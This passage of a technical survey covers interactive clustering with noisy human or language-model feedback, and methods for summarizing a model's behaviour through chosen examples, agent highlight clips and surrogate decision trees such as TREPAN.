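| Three groups | 20.0% | 29.2% | 40.5% |

The slip halves the target's weight, but a single correct answer about dolphin and zebra would restore the values in the middle column exactly. If the learner had eliminated contradicted hypotheses, which is equivalent to an infinite β, the slip would have removed the target permanently.

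### When the weights converge on the target

Dasgupta and Tosh's consistency theorem relies on the two assumptions about fallible experts described earlier. The first is that experts are more likely to give the right answer to each atomic question than any single wrong one, by at least some margin λ. The second is that displayed errors have at least some fixed chance of getting a response.

If the number of hypotheses is finite, the prior gives the target $h^*$ some weight and β is small enough, then with probability 1

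$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\pi_t(h^*) = 1,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the distribution after *t* rounds. The proof follows the quantity $1/\pi_t(h^*)$. A false answer can raise it in a given round, but the first assumption makes it fall on average. The second keeps the fall from stalling before the target has all the weight.

A β of at most λ/2 is small enough. For yes-or-no questions and an expert who is right 90% of the time, λ is 0.8, so β can be 0.4 and each contradiction cuts a hypothesis's weight by a third. If the expert is right only 55% of the time, β must drop to 0.05 and each contradiction cuts the weight by only about 5%. Learning from a less reliable expert therefore takes many more rounds.

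In practice, the prior can violate the requirement by giving the true clustering zero weight. This happened on many of Patron and colleagues' data sets, including MNIST, when they allowed links to only two nearest neighbours instead of five. After about 60 questions, this setting ranked last of those they tried, because no answer can raise a weight of zero.

### Fitting a tree to corrections

For hierarchies, Vikram and Dasgupta treat each correction as a rule that the tree must obey. They call a correction such as ({dolphin, whale}, zebra) a *triplet constraint*. A 1981 algorithm called BUILD takes a list of these constraints and either finds a tree that satisfies them all or reports that none exists. Suppose a biologist has given three:

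- ({dolphin, whale}, zebra)
- ({whale, zebra}, mouse)
- ({elephant, zebra}, dolphin)

BUILD draws a line between the first two species in each constraint, so it connects dolphin to whale, whale to zebra, and elephant to zebra. Connected species must stay together at the top split. The lines join four species and leave out the mouse, so the tree first separates the mouse from the rest. This satisfies the second constraint, and BUILD drops it. Among the other four species, the remaining lines join dolphin to whale and elephant to zebra, so the next split separates those two pairs:

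((dolphin, whale), (elephant, zebra)), mouse

If the biologist had also given ({dolphin, mouse}, whale), the lines would have connected all five species at the start. No top split would have been possible, which would have proved that the constraints contradicted each other.

BUILD doesn't use the items' measurements. If the collection also includes a rabbit that appears in no constraint, BUILD may pair it with the mouse or the dolphin, because both trees satisfy the constraints. Vikram and Dasgupta therefore combine the constraints with a prior called the Dirichlet diffusion tree, which treats each item's measurements as the end point of a random path that follows earlier paths for a while and then branches off. Items whose paths separate late tend to have similar measurements, so the prior gives more weight to trees that keep similar items together.

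There are too many trees to list, so the learner samples them. It repeatedly moves a random subtree to another branch, accepting or rejecting each move by a rule that makes trees appear in proportion to their weight. It picks the new branch by working down from the root and avoiding any path that would break a constraint. Under ({dolphin, whale}, zebra), for example, it can't reattach the zebra inside the smallest cluster that contains dolphin and whale. Vikram and Dasgupta prove that, even with the constraints, the permitted moves can turn any valid tree into any other. When a new correction arrives, BUILD rebuilds only the smallest cluster that contains the two species the correction puts together.

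This sampler cannot handle contradictory corrections, which are likely when several experts contribute. Chatziafratis, Niazadeh and Charikar (2018), in *Hierarchical Clustering with Structural Constraints*, allow for them by using a cost function instead of a prior:

$$\text{cost}(T) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,|T_{ij}|.$$

$w_{ij}$ is the similarity of items *i* and *j*, and $|T_{ij}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster in tree *T* that contains both. A tree with a low total separates similar items only near the bottom. If BUILD finds a contradiction, the learner adds a penalty for violated constraints and looks for a tree that keeps the new total low. Finding the best tree is computationally intractable, but with *k* constraints on *n* items, their algorithm comes within a factor of order $k\sqrt{\log n}$ of the optimum, a guarantee that weakens as the experts supply more constraints.

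### Confident mistakes

The sampled trees also show where the learner is uncertain. Vikram and Dasgupta restrict each sampled tree to the items in a snapshot, count the edges between each pair of items, and compute the variance of each pair's count across the trees. If mouse and rabbit are two edges apart in every tree, the variance is 0. If dolphin and whale are two edges apart in half the trees and five apart in the other half, it is 2.25. A snapshot's score is the highest variance among its pairs. The learner draws 20 random snapshots of ten items each and shows the one with the highest score.

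A learner that relies on this score alone can settle on a wrong tree. Suppose the measurements mostly describe body shape, so every sampled tree groups the dolphin with the shark. Because the trees agree, the variance is zero, and the learner keeps selecting other animals to show. Vikram and Dasgupta point out that the learner's uncertainty depends heavily on the prior, which is "ultimately quite arbitrary". They therefore alternate high-variance snapshots with random ones, which can include any three species however certain the learner is about them. This is a slow way to check a single triple, since in a collection of 93 animals a random snapshot of ten contains a given triple about once in 1,080 rounds. However, a misplaced group makes many triples wrong, and any one of them will reveal the problem.

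Random snapshots are also needed to estimate the error rate. High-variance snapshots would distort the estimate through *selection bias*, because the learner selects them for their uncertainty.

Structural query-by-committee is safer in theory, because the target always keeps some weight and the learner will eventually draw two hypotheses that disagree about the error. But this can take a long time if the target starts with very little weight. In their clustering experiments, Dasgupta and Tosh also used a faster variant that compares many candidate snapshots and always shows the most uncertain one, which means it could again overlook a mistake made with high confidence.

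Hypotheses may also differ in ways the user doesn't care about. Tosh and Hsu let the user define which differences matter. Someone who only wants to know which documents belong with a particular document can treat two clusterings as identical if that document's cluster is the same in both. The learner then chooses the question that most reduces the average difference among the remaining hypotheses, whatever the answer is.

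### What choosing snapshots gains

Vikram and Dasgupta's experiments comparing display sizes also tested how to choose the ten items. The four data sets were 150 randomly sampled MNIST digits, 150 randomly sampled newsgroup articles, iris flowers, and 93 animals. The simulated expert gave one correction every 100 sampler steps. Error was the share of the target's triplets missing from the learner's tree, averaged over four runs.

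| What the simulated expert saw | Rank by speed of learning |
|---|---|
| The entire tree | 1 |
| Ten items, alternating between high-variance and random | 2 |
| Ten items with high variance | 3 |
| Ten random items | 4 |
| Three random items | 5 |

Alternating was the best of the realistic options. On three of the four data sets, trees built with corrections also fit the measurements better than trees sampled without them. Vikram and Dasgupta suggest that the constraints may help the sampler find good trees it would otherwise miss.

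Dasgupta and Tosh ran flat-clustering tests on wines, irises and 150 MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Their program corrected a random error in a ten-item snapshot after every 50 passes of the sampler. On the iris data, the learner reached the target even though the prior favoured other clusterings. These tests don't show how much choosing the snapshots helped, because the comparison learner received answers about random pairs instead of random ten-item snapshots. In a further test, they trained a classifier on the full MNIST collection, and 1,250 labels for images chosen by the algorithm gave the same error as 2,500 labels for random images. This test does measure the benefit of choosing what to ask about, but each question concerned a single image rather than a snapshot.

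Patron and colleagues compared chosen and random questions within the same model on 16 data sets. Each chosen question was about the pair whose answer the learner was least able to predict. Random questions did about as well with three or fewer true clusters, but clearly worse with five or more. On MNIST, 100 random questions raised the score from 0.56 to 0.62, while 100 chosen ones raised it to 0.83.

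Programs supplied the answers in all of these experiments, which probably overstates the benefit of choosing the questions. A program that errs 10% of the time errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, but a person is more likely to err on ambiguous pairs, which are often the ones the learner is uncertain about. Patron and colleagues acknowledge this and derive how a learner should choose pairs if it knew the expert's error rate for each one. It would favour pairs that it is uncertain about but the expert finds easy, and it would skip any pair on which the expert can only guess.

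### Splitting and merging whole clusters

Users can also give feedback on whole clusters. *Local algorithms for interactive clustering* (Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski, 2013) studies a setting where the user asks the learner to split a cluster or merge two, without saying how. The learner may change only the clusters in the request. This restriction suits a news site, for example, where other services already depend on the existing grouping of articles.

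To carry out the requests, the learner first builds a tree by starting with single items and repeatedly joining the two most similar groups. To split a cluster, it finds the branching nearest the root that separates the cluster's items and divides the cluster there. To merge two clusters, it finds the deepest node that contains a large enough share of both. The items under that node become a new cluster, and the others stay where they were.

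Awasthi and colleagues prove that this works under a *stability* assumption: any part of a target cluster is more similar, on average, to the rest of its own cluster than to any part of another. Suppose the user requests a merge only when at least a share η > ½ of each cluster belongs to the same target cluster. For *n* items and *k* target clusters, the learner then reaches the target after at most

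$$\delta_o \ \text{splits} \quad\text{and}\quad 2(\delta_u + k)\,\log_{1/(1-\eta)} n \ \text{merges}.$$

Here $\delta_o$ is the number of extra target clusters mixed into the current clusters, and $\delta_u$ is the number of extra pieces into which the current clustering divides the target clusters. With 10,000 articles, 20 target topics, η = 75% and $\delta_o = \delta_u = 10$, the bound is 10 splits and about 400 merges.

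That is far below the 5,000 or more answers that pairwise questions alone would need. Fewer answers are enough because, under the stability assumption, every target cluster is already a node of the tree, so the user only has to steer the learner to the right nodes. If the similarities reflect habitat and the user wants zoological classes, the assumption fails and the bound no longer applies.

Awasthi and colleagues argue that people can easily spot a mixed cluster, and that answering questions about pairs takes much more effort. This is plausible for a cluster of 20 headlines. With 5,000 articles, the user would have to judge from a sample or a summary, and might miss a small group that doesn't belong. Dasgupta and Tosh leave open how to combine the two kinds of feedback. A request to split a cluster implies that at least one pair in it doesn't belong together, but it doesn't identify which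 pair, so it doesn't answer any atomic question.

### Language models in the expert's place

Several recent systems ask a language model these questions instead of a person, which is cheaper. *ClusterFusion* (2025) uses a language model to name the topics in a sample of texts, then makes one call per text to assign it a topic, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of texts. On one data set, its accuracy was 64% higher, in relative terms, than that of a comparable method, and it cost less than two cents more.

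In *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026) use 1,435 calls to a language model to judge which texts belong together in nine data sets, including one of bank customers' questions sorted by what the customer wants. Its answers matched human labels for 89% of the pairs they put together and 98% of the pairs they kept apart. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because with 77 equally common types of banking question, about 99% of random pairs belong apart.

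The benefit depended on how the learner used these answers. Ordinary k-means, with no feedback, put 53.1% of texts in the right cluster on average. Nie and colleagues' method raised this to 58.8% by applying a limited penalty for violating an answer. They also gave the same answers to an older algorithm that treats each one as a strict rule. On the eight data sets where it produced results, that algorithm averaged 53.0%, compared with 54.5% for k-means without feedback.

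Strict rules do such damage partly because errors spread. Many systems make fewer calls by skipping questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, they assume that A matches C. In *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, Gui and Shen (2026) calculate the effect of one wrong answer on 100 records that all describe the same thing. If the system first compares one record with all the others, a wrong "different" cuts off a single record and makes 99 pairs wrong. If the questions instead link the records in a chain, a wrong answer in the middle separates 50 records from the other 50 and makes 2,500 pairs wrong. In simulations with a 10% error rate, the order that starts with one record against all the others wrongly separated 17% of pairs, and a random order wrongly separated 46%.

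Gui and Shen also tested real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024, on 62,423 pairs of citation records in which both records referred to the same paper. The model got 6.6% of the pairs wrong. Each wrong answer led to an average of 1.23 wrong pairs when the system compared one record with all the others first, and 2.31 when it asked in random order. The average was lowest, at 0.85, when the system asked about the most similar pairs first, because the model rarely erred on the similar pairs that this order relied on. When Gui and Shen spread the same number of errors evenly over the pairs, the average for this order rose to 3.48. The overall error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how much harm a language model's mistakes will do.

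*Metric k-clustering using only Weak Comparison Oracles* (Raychaudhury, Esmailpour and Galhotra, 2026) offers some theoretical reassurance about random errors. It studies a learner that can ask only which of two pairs of items is closer together, and may get wrong answers. The learner finds a clustering whose objective value is within a constant factor of the best possible with *k* clusters, although it may use many more than *k* clusters.

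A clustering with low cost in this sense may still not suit its user. Someone who wants rocks sorted by value can put that in the prompt, but people often discover what they want only when they see a grouping they dislike. Without that instruction, a language model may sort by geology every time. Asking again is unlikely to help, because repeated answers from one source are unlikely to be independent. Patron and colleagues query each pair only once for this reason. If the language model consistently prefers the wrong criterion, more answers only reinforce the error, as with the biologist's false belief about hyenas.

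## Summarizing a model by selected examples

A snapshot lets an expert check a few of a model's outputs. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know how it behaves in general but may have time to look at only six or ten cases, so those cases have to represent the rest of its behavior.

Which examples to show depends on what the reader needs to find out. A bank manager who wants to know what kind of application the loan network usually refuses needs to see typical refusals. A manager choosing between two networks needs to see applications on which they disagree, because even typical applications don't help with the choice if both networks make the same decision.

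### Typical cases and exceptions

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, call typical examples *prototypes* and the examples that the prototypes represent badly *criticisms*. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, needs a *kernel*, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two items are. Given *n* items, it looks for a set *S* of prototypes that minimizes the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* between the prototypes and the whole collection:

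$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term is the same for every choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many items, and the third penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm greedily adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the discrepancy lowest.

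Suppose the bank's network has refused eight applications:

- Four small loans: $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 over two years, and $2,000 over three years.
- Three larger loans: $8,000, $9,000 and $10,000 over two years.
- One loan of $5,000 over nine years.

Let $1,000 or one year count as one unit of distance, and let the similarity of two applications at distance *d* be $2^{-d^2}$. An application then has similarity 1 to itself, ½ to one a unit away, and almost 0 to any application in another group.

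The algorithm first selects $2,000 over two years, which gives a discrepancy of 0.598 as the only prototype, the lowest of the eight. It then tries each remaining application alongside it. Adding $2,000 over three years lowers the discrepancy only to 0.410, because it nearly repeats the first prototype. Adding the nine-year loan lowers it to 0.285, and adding $9,000 over two years lowers it to 0.160, so the algorithm selects the $9,000 loan. A manager who sees only these two prototypes might conclude that the network refuses short loans.

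To find criticisms, the algorithm compares each item's average similarity to the whole collection with its average similarity to the prototypes. The difference is the *witness function*:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j).$$

| Refused application | Average similarity to all eight | Average similarity to the two prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
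| $1,000 or $3,000, two years | 0.227 | 0.250 | −0.023 |
| $2,000, three years | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| $8,000 or $10,000, two years | 0.195 | 0.250 | −0.055 |
| $5,000, nine years | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.125 |

The nine-year loan has the largest value, so it becomes the criticism and shows the manager that not all the loans are short-term. The algorithm ignores the sign of the witness function, so a criticism can also be an item that the prototypes overrepresent. When the algorithm selects several criticisms, it keeps them diverse by adding a term, the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two criticisms with similarity *s*, this term is $\ln(1-s^2)$, which is zero if they have nothing in common and falls steeply as they become nearly identical.

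With a budget of three prototypes, the algorithm would have picked the nine-year loan anyway, because it makes up an eighth of the collection. If it were one application in several thousand, the algorithm would pick many ordinary applications before it.

The greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score, but only under strict conditions, which Jitkrittum (2017) lists in a set of slides. For eight items, one condition is that the similarity between any two different items is at most 1/621 of an item's similarity to itself. A collection like that has no groups to summarize, so for most real data the greedy search is a reasonable heuristic without a guarantee.

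Kim and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animals. Participants saw six groups, such as different kinds of fox, and had to assign a new photograph to one of them. According to the results Jitkrittum reproduces, they were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random photographs and 56% with every photograph. They answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking about a minute per question. But only four people took part. If the questions were split evenly, each condition received about 18 answers, so adding criticisms produced roughly two more correct answers than prototypes alone.

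MMD-critic summarizes a collection of items, so it reveals something about a model only if the model affects which items are in the collection or how their similarity is measured. In the bank example, the network determined which applications were in the collection. Kim and colleagues used a neural network's internal representations to measure the similarity of dog photographs, and the criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture.

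### Covering the model's reasons

A model may refuse two similar applications for different reasons, and their similarity would not show this. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, estimates the reasons for one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum of a few features that imitates the model near that input. Their *submodular pick* method then chooses which explained predictions to show.

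Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the weight that feature *j* has in the explanation of case *i*. A feature's importance is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, and the value of a set *V* of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$\text{coverage}(V)=\sum_j I_j\,\mathbf{1}[\,W_{ij}>0 \text{ for some } i\in V\,].$$

In an example with five refusals and every weight equal to 1, income appears in three explanations, debt and repayment term in two each, and job history in one.

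| Refusal | Features in its explanation | Coverage alone | Coverage added after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income, debt | 3.15 | – |
| B | Income, debt | 3.15 | 0 |
| C | Income, job history | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| D | Repayment term | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| E | Repayment term | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A greedy search selects A and then D. B covers as much as A by itself but adds nothing once A is selected. Coverage has such diminishing returns for any data, so the 63% guarantee always applies to it.

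The weakness is that a feature counts as fully covered once it appears in a single example. If a long repayment term hurts most applicants but helps a few, one example covers "repayment term", and the reader may never learn that a long term can also help.

### Agents that act over time

An *agent* is a program that takes a sequence of actions, such as steering a car or playing a game. Its *policy* determines which action it takes in each situation, or *state*. Most states reveal little about the policy. For example, a viewer could watch an agent drive down an empty road for an hour and not learn much about how it drives.

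HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects the states in which the choice of action matters most. It works with agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning by trial and reward. Such an agent often keeps an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the original formula for a state's importance:

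$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent many times, ranks the states by score and shows a short clip around each of the top few. A state's score is the difference in expected reward between the best and worst actions available there. If a car is approaching its exit, and the expected reward is 10 for leaving the motorway and 2 for driving on, the state scores 8. On an empty stretch, where staying in lane is worth 10 and changing lanes 9.8, the score is 0.2.

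These clips may all show the same kind of moment, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV skips states that are too similar to ones already chosen. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues also measured a state's importance by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, rather than the best and worst. The game accepts nine actions, but several are redundant and always have low values, so the gap between best and worst would not identify the important moments.

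The formula uses the agent's own estimates, so a state scores close to zero if the agent wrongly rates every action as equally good, even if one of those actions causes a crash.

Septon and colleagues tested whether HIGHLIGHTS helped people work out agents' priorities, such as whether a driving agent prioritized speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. The comparison group saw moments sampled at random from the agent's runs. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pac-Man (159 participants) but made no significant difference in motorway driving (127 participants). Bar charts showing the agent's expected rewards for each action, split by type of reward, helped in both. Seeing an agent's expected rewards apparently helps people infer its priorities more than seeing better-chosen moments does.

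### Comparing two agents

In the original HIGHLIGHTS study, the clips helped viewers rank three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. The clips are less helpful for comparing agents that are all fairly good. Amitai and Amir (2022) explain in *I Don't Think So* that two competent agents often rate the same states as critical, such as a narrow escape or the last step before the goal, and take the same correct action there. HIGHLIGHTS then produces nearly identical clips, even if the agents behave differently almost everywhere else.

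Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for the differences directly:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state, the program also asks the second agent what it would do.
2. When the answers differ, the second agent takes over in a copy of the game for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up.
3. The second agent returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader's game continues.
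4. After several games, the agents swap roles.

Many disagreements are trivial. One agent overtakes a lorry on the left and the other on the right, and a few seconds later both are in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how different the outcomes are. It rescales both agents' values to a common range, adds them together to get a joint value $V(s)$, and computes

$$|V(s_{\text{leader}})-V(s_{\text{other}})|$$

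for the last state that each agent reaches. If the agents rate one final state 0.9 and 0.8 and the other 0.3 and 0.4, the disagreement scores 1.0. The overtaking example scores about 0.

Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people and three agents that play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two about 50,000. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. With only five clips, one odd moment can strongly affect how viewers judge an agent. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, and viewers described it as indecisive.

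A second study asked 45 people which of two cars gave more priority to things like speed or distance. Disagreement clips worked significantly better for one pair of cars but not the other. Chance again affected the results, because in some clips one car happened to have an empty lane and so looked faster than a car that the researchers had trained to go fast.

Disagreement clips help a buyer choose between two agents, but they don't help the buyer decide whether either is good enough, because they leave out every mistake that both agents make.

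### How readers fill the gaps

No summary shows every state, so readers must predict how the agent will act in the states left out. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) studies two ways they might do this. In the first, which corresponds to imitation learning, the reader finds the most similar state in the summary and assumes that the agent will do the same thing. In the second, which corresponds to inverse reinforcement learning, the reader works out what the agent is trying to achieve and then how it would get there.

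A reader who imitates the agent needs example states spread out so that every new state is close to one of them, while a reader who infers the agent's goals needs sequences of actions that rule out other goals. A handful of these sequences may be enough. Lage and colleagues wrote a program to simulate each kind of reader, then selected the examples from which that program could best reconstruct the agent's policy.

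They tried every combination of summary and simulated reader on a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment. The simulated readers generally did much worse with a summary made for the other kind of reader. The exception was Pac-Man, where the goal-inferring reader did about as well with either summary.

Next, 147 people replaced the programs, but only in the HIV and grid tasks. Each person saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in each of nine new states.

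| Share of actions predicted correctly | HIV treatment | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reader, matching summary | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Simulated reader, mismatched summary | 33% | 11–22% |
| People with the summary for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| People with the summary for inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation and only one described inferring a goal, so it makes sense that the summary for imitators worked better. On the grid, the choice of summary made no difference, but participants who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while those who described imitating got 27%. However, people chose their own approach, so those who inferred the goal may have been better at the task anyway.

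Real readers also relied on features that neither program used. Lage and colleagues told participants that the agent on the grid responded only to the colours of tiles, but some still decided it was heading for the centre of the screen. Before selecting examples for an imagined reader, a designer should find out how actual readers generalize from examples.

Another option is to describe the pattern in an agent's behaviour in words. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to write descriptions of agents from logs of their behaviour. Of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written description to HIGHLIGHTS clips. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, the descriptions gave no significant advantage.

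### Time series in intensive care and finance

A model that predicts a patient's heart rate has no actions to rank, and most of its predictions concern uneventful stretches. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, let the user define what makes a stretch important. They supply three measures: how steeply the series rises or falls, how far it goes outside a normal range, and how abruptly its trend changes. INSIGHTS then builds a summary as follows:

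1. It scores every moment on each measure and sorts the moments into one queue per measure.
2. It takes the queues in turn. From the front of each, it considers a small number of candidates, each with the stretch of data around it.
3. It adds the candidate that is least like anything already in the summary, judged by its distance to the closest example there.
4. It continues until the summary is full. The user can also ask for a few stretches of average importance.

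INSIGHTS measures distance with *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses two series in time to line them up. It therefore matches a sudden rise in one series with the same rise one step later in the other. A point-by-point comparison could make the two series look quite different.

Eini Porat and colleagues first tested this on artificial series with four types of marked event. A six-example summary from INSIGHTS included all four types. ProtoDash, which selects weighted prototypes, found three, random selection found one, and MMD-critic found none. The test favoured INSIGHTS because the events were gradual developments, sudden surges and values out of bounds, which is almost exactly what its three measures detect. MMD-critic selects for what is common in the data, so it missed these uncommon events.

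Three intensive-care clinicians then looked at summaries of a heart-rate model. Random examples rarely prompted comments on how the model behaved. ProtoDash's examples were individually useful but overlapped. With INSIGHTS, the clinicians also noticed how the model handled oscillations, and one correctly spotted that it relied heavily on the last three readings. A clinician who started with INSIGHTS learned nothing more from the other summaries, while those who saw it later still learned something new from it. The clinicians still wanted to know what had driven particular predictions.

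The user study had 103 participants, mostly science and engineering students. Each saw six examples of a simple model's share price predictions, then tried to recognize that model's predictions among three options in four new cases, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The 49 people who saw examples selected by INSIGHTS were right 77% of the time (95% confidence interval 71–83%), and the 54 who saw examples selected by ProtoDash were right 68% of the time (62–74%).

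The difference of nine percentage points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6, or a Cohen's *h* of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. With a *p*-value of 0.08, it could also be due to chance. Most of the gap came from two questions, on which the INSIGHTS group did about 20% better. Both groups did far better than guessing, so six well-chosen examples can convey how a very simple model works, in this case one that repeated the previous price with some noise added.

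### Choosing the examples

The number of examples has to suit both the data and the reader's patience. In the loan example, the discrepancy falls from 0.598 with one prototype to 0.160 with two and 0.098 with three, so the second prototype reduces it much more than the third. A designer can plot the discrepancy against the number of prototypes and stop adding them where the curve flattens. More variety can also make a summary worse, as Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) found in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a study of typical and extreme moments.

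Sequeira and Gervasio analysed the answers of 77 people who were shown clips of three Frogger agents. One agent played well, one was overcautious on the road, and one avoided water so strongly that it never crossed the river. Viewers judged how far each agent could get in the game and how much help it needed. The researchers then scored the difference between these judgements and the agents' actual records, from 0 if the relative standing of the three agents matched to 1 if it was as different as possible.

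| Clips shown | Mismatch on how far agents get | Mismatch on who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Four favourable moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Four difficult moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Four common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two common, two rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Viewers who saw clips of common situations were very good at judging how far the agents would get but very bad at judging which agents needed help. Clips of rare situations had the opposite effect. Showing two common and two rare situations worked well for both questions, which supports Kim and colleagues' case for showing prototypes together with exceptions. The summary with one clip of every kind had more clips but did worse, and viewers were least confident after watching it. Half of its clips showed rare situations or an agent unsure what to do, and Sequeira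 and Gervasio think this led viewers to underestimate the agents.

Viewers could not tell that those moments were unusual, because a clip of a near-collision looks the same whether near-collisions happen on one trip in ten or one in ten thousand. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on overall performance and a short note on what each clip illustrates, though they did not test either. For the refused loans, the labels could read "four of eight refusals are like this", "three of eight" and "one of eight". The learner has to get these counts from the full collection or estimate them from a separate random sample, because the displayed examples have the same selection bias as high-variance snapshots.

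## Summarizing a model by rules or a small tree

Selected examples leave the reader to guess how the model treats every other case. A rule such as "refuse anyone who earns less than $30,000" covers every applicant below that income, including those nobody has looked at. The usual way to get such rules from a neural network is to fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the network, such as the bank's small decision tree.

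### Trading fidelity for size

A surrogate should agree with the original model and be short enough to read. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, combine the two aims in one formula. If the measure of error is how often the two models disagree, the surrogate for a model *f* is

$$s^*=\arg\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \Pr_{x\sim P}[\,s(x)\neq f(x)\,]+\lambda\,\Omega(s).$$

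Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of simple models allowed, *P* is a distribution of inputs, Ω(*s*) is the size of the surrogate, and λ is the penalty per unit of size. The first term is one minus the fidelity.

Suppose the bank considers three trees and measures size by the number of questions. The last three columns give each tree's total under three penalties, with the lowest total in bold.

| The tree asks about | Fidelity | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.10 |
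|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 0.16 | 0.18 | **0.25** |
| Income, debt | 93% | 0.09 | **0.13** | 0.27 |
| Income, debt, repayment term | 95% | **0.08** | 0.14 | 0.35 |

When λ is 0.03, a question must remove at least three percentage points of disagreement to be worth including. The question about the repayment term removes only two, so the bank gets the two-question tree, and fidelity falls from 95% to 93%. The network still treats long loans differently, but the expert can no longer see this in the summary.

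The right penalty depends on how much the expert is willing to read. In Popordanoska and colleagues' experiments, the surrogates usually had between 5 and 30 rules for data sets of hundreds or thousands of examples. The rules were meant to help a supervisor find and correct the model's mistakes.

### TREPAN

Programs that learn decision trees usually add one question at a time, and each question splits the remaining examples among its branches. With 300 patients, a branch four questions down may have fewer than 20 left, too few to choose the next question well.

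Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that a surrogate need not run out of examples, because the network can label as many new inputs as the program generates. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. It replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's own answers.
2. It picks the branch where a further question could raise fidelity most. The score is the share of inputs that reach the branch, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
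3. It generates random inputs that satisfy all the earlier answers on that branch, until it has at least 1,000 examples there, and asks the network to label them.
4. It adds the question that best separates the network's classes. This can be a compound question, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.
5. It repeats this until the tree reaches a size limit, or until every branch almost certainly contains a single class.

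For example, a branch with 90% fidelity that 40% of inputs reach scores 0.04. A branch with 50% fidelity scores 0.05 and so comes first, even though only 10% of inputs reach it.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and compared them with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
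|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, significantly so on all but the promoter task. They were also smaller. On the protein-coding DNA task, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees, although TREPAN's compound questions contained 36 conditions in total.

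### Which inputs the surrogate has to match

TREPAN samples each feature separately, so it can generate a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. The network still outputs a prediction for this impossible applicant, and the tree may use up one of its splits reproducing that prediction.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features. To add a question deep in the tree, their algorithm uses this distribution to sample only inputs that reach that branch. An older method generated inputs at random and discarded those that didn't reach the branch, so if one input in a thousand reached it, the method needed about a thousand draws for each usable input.

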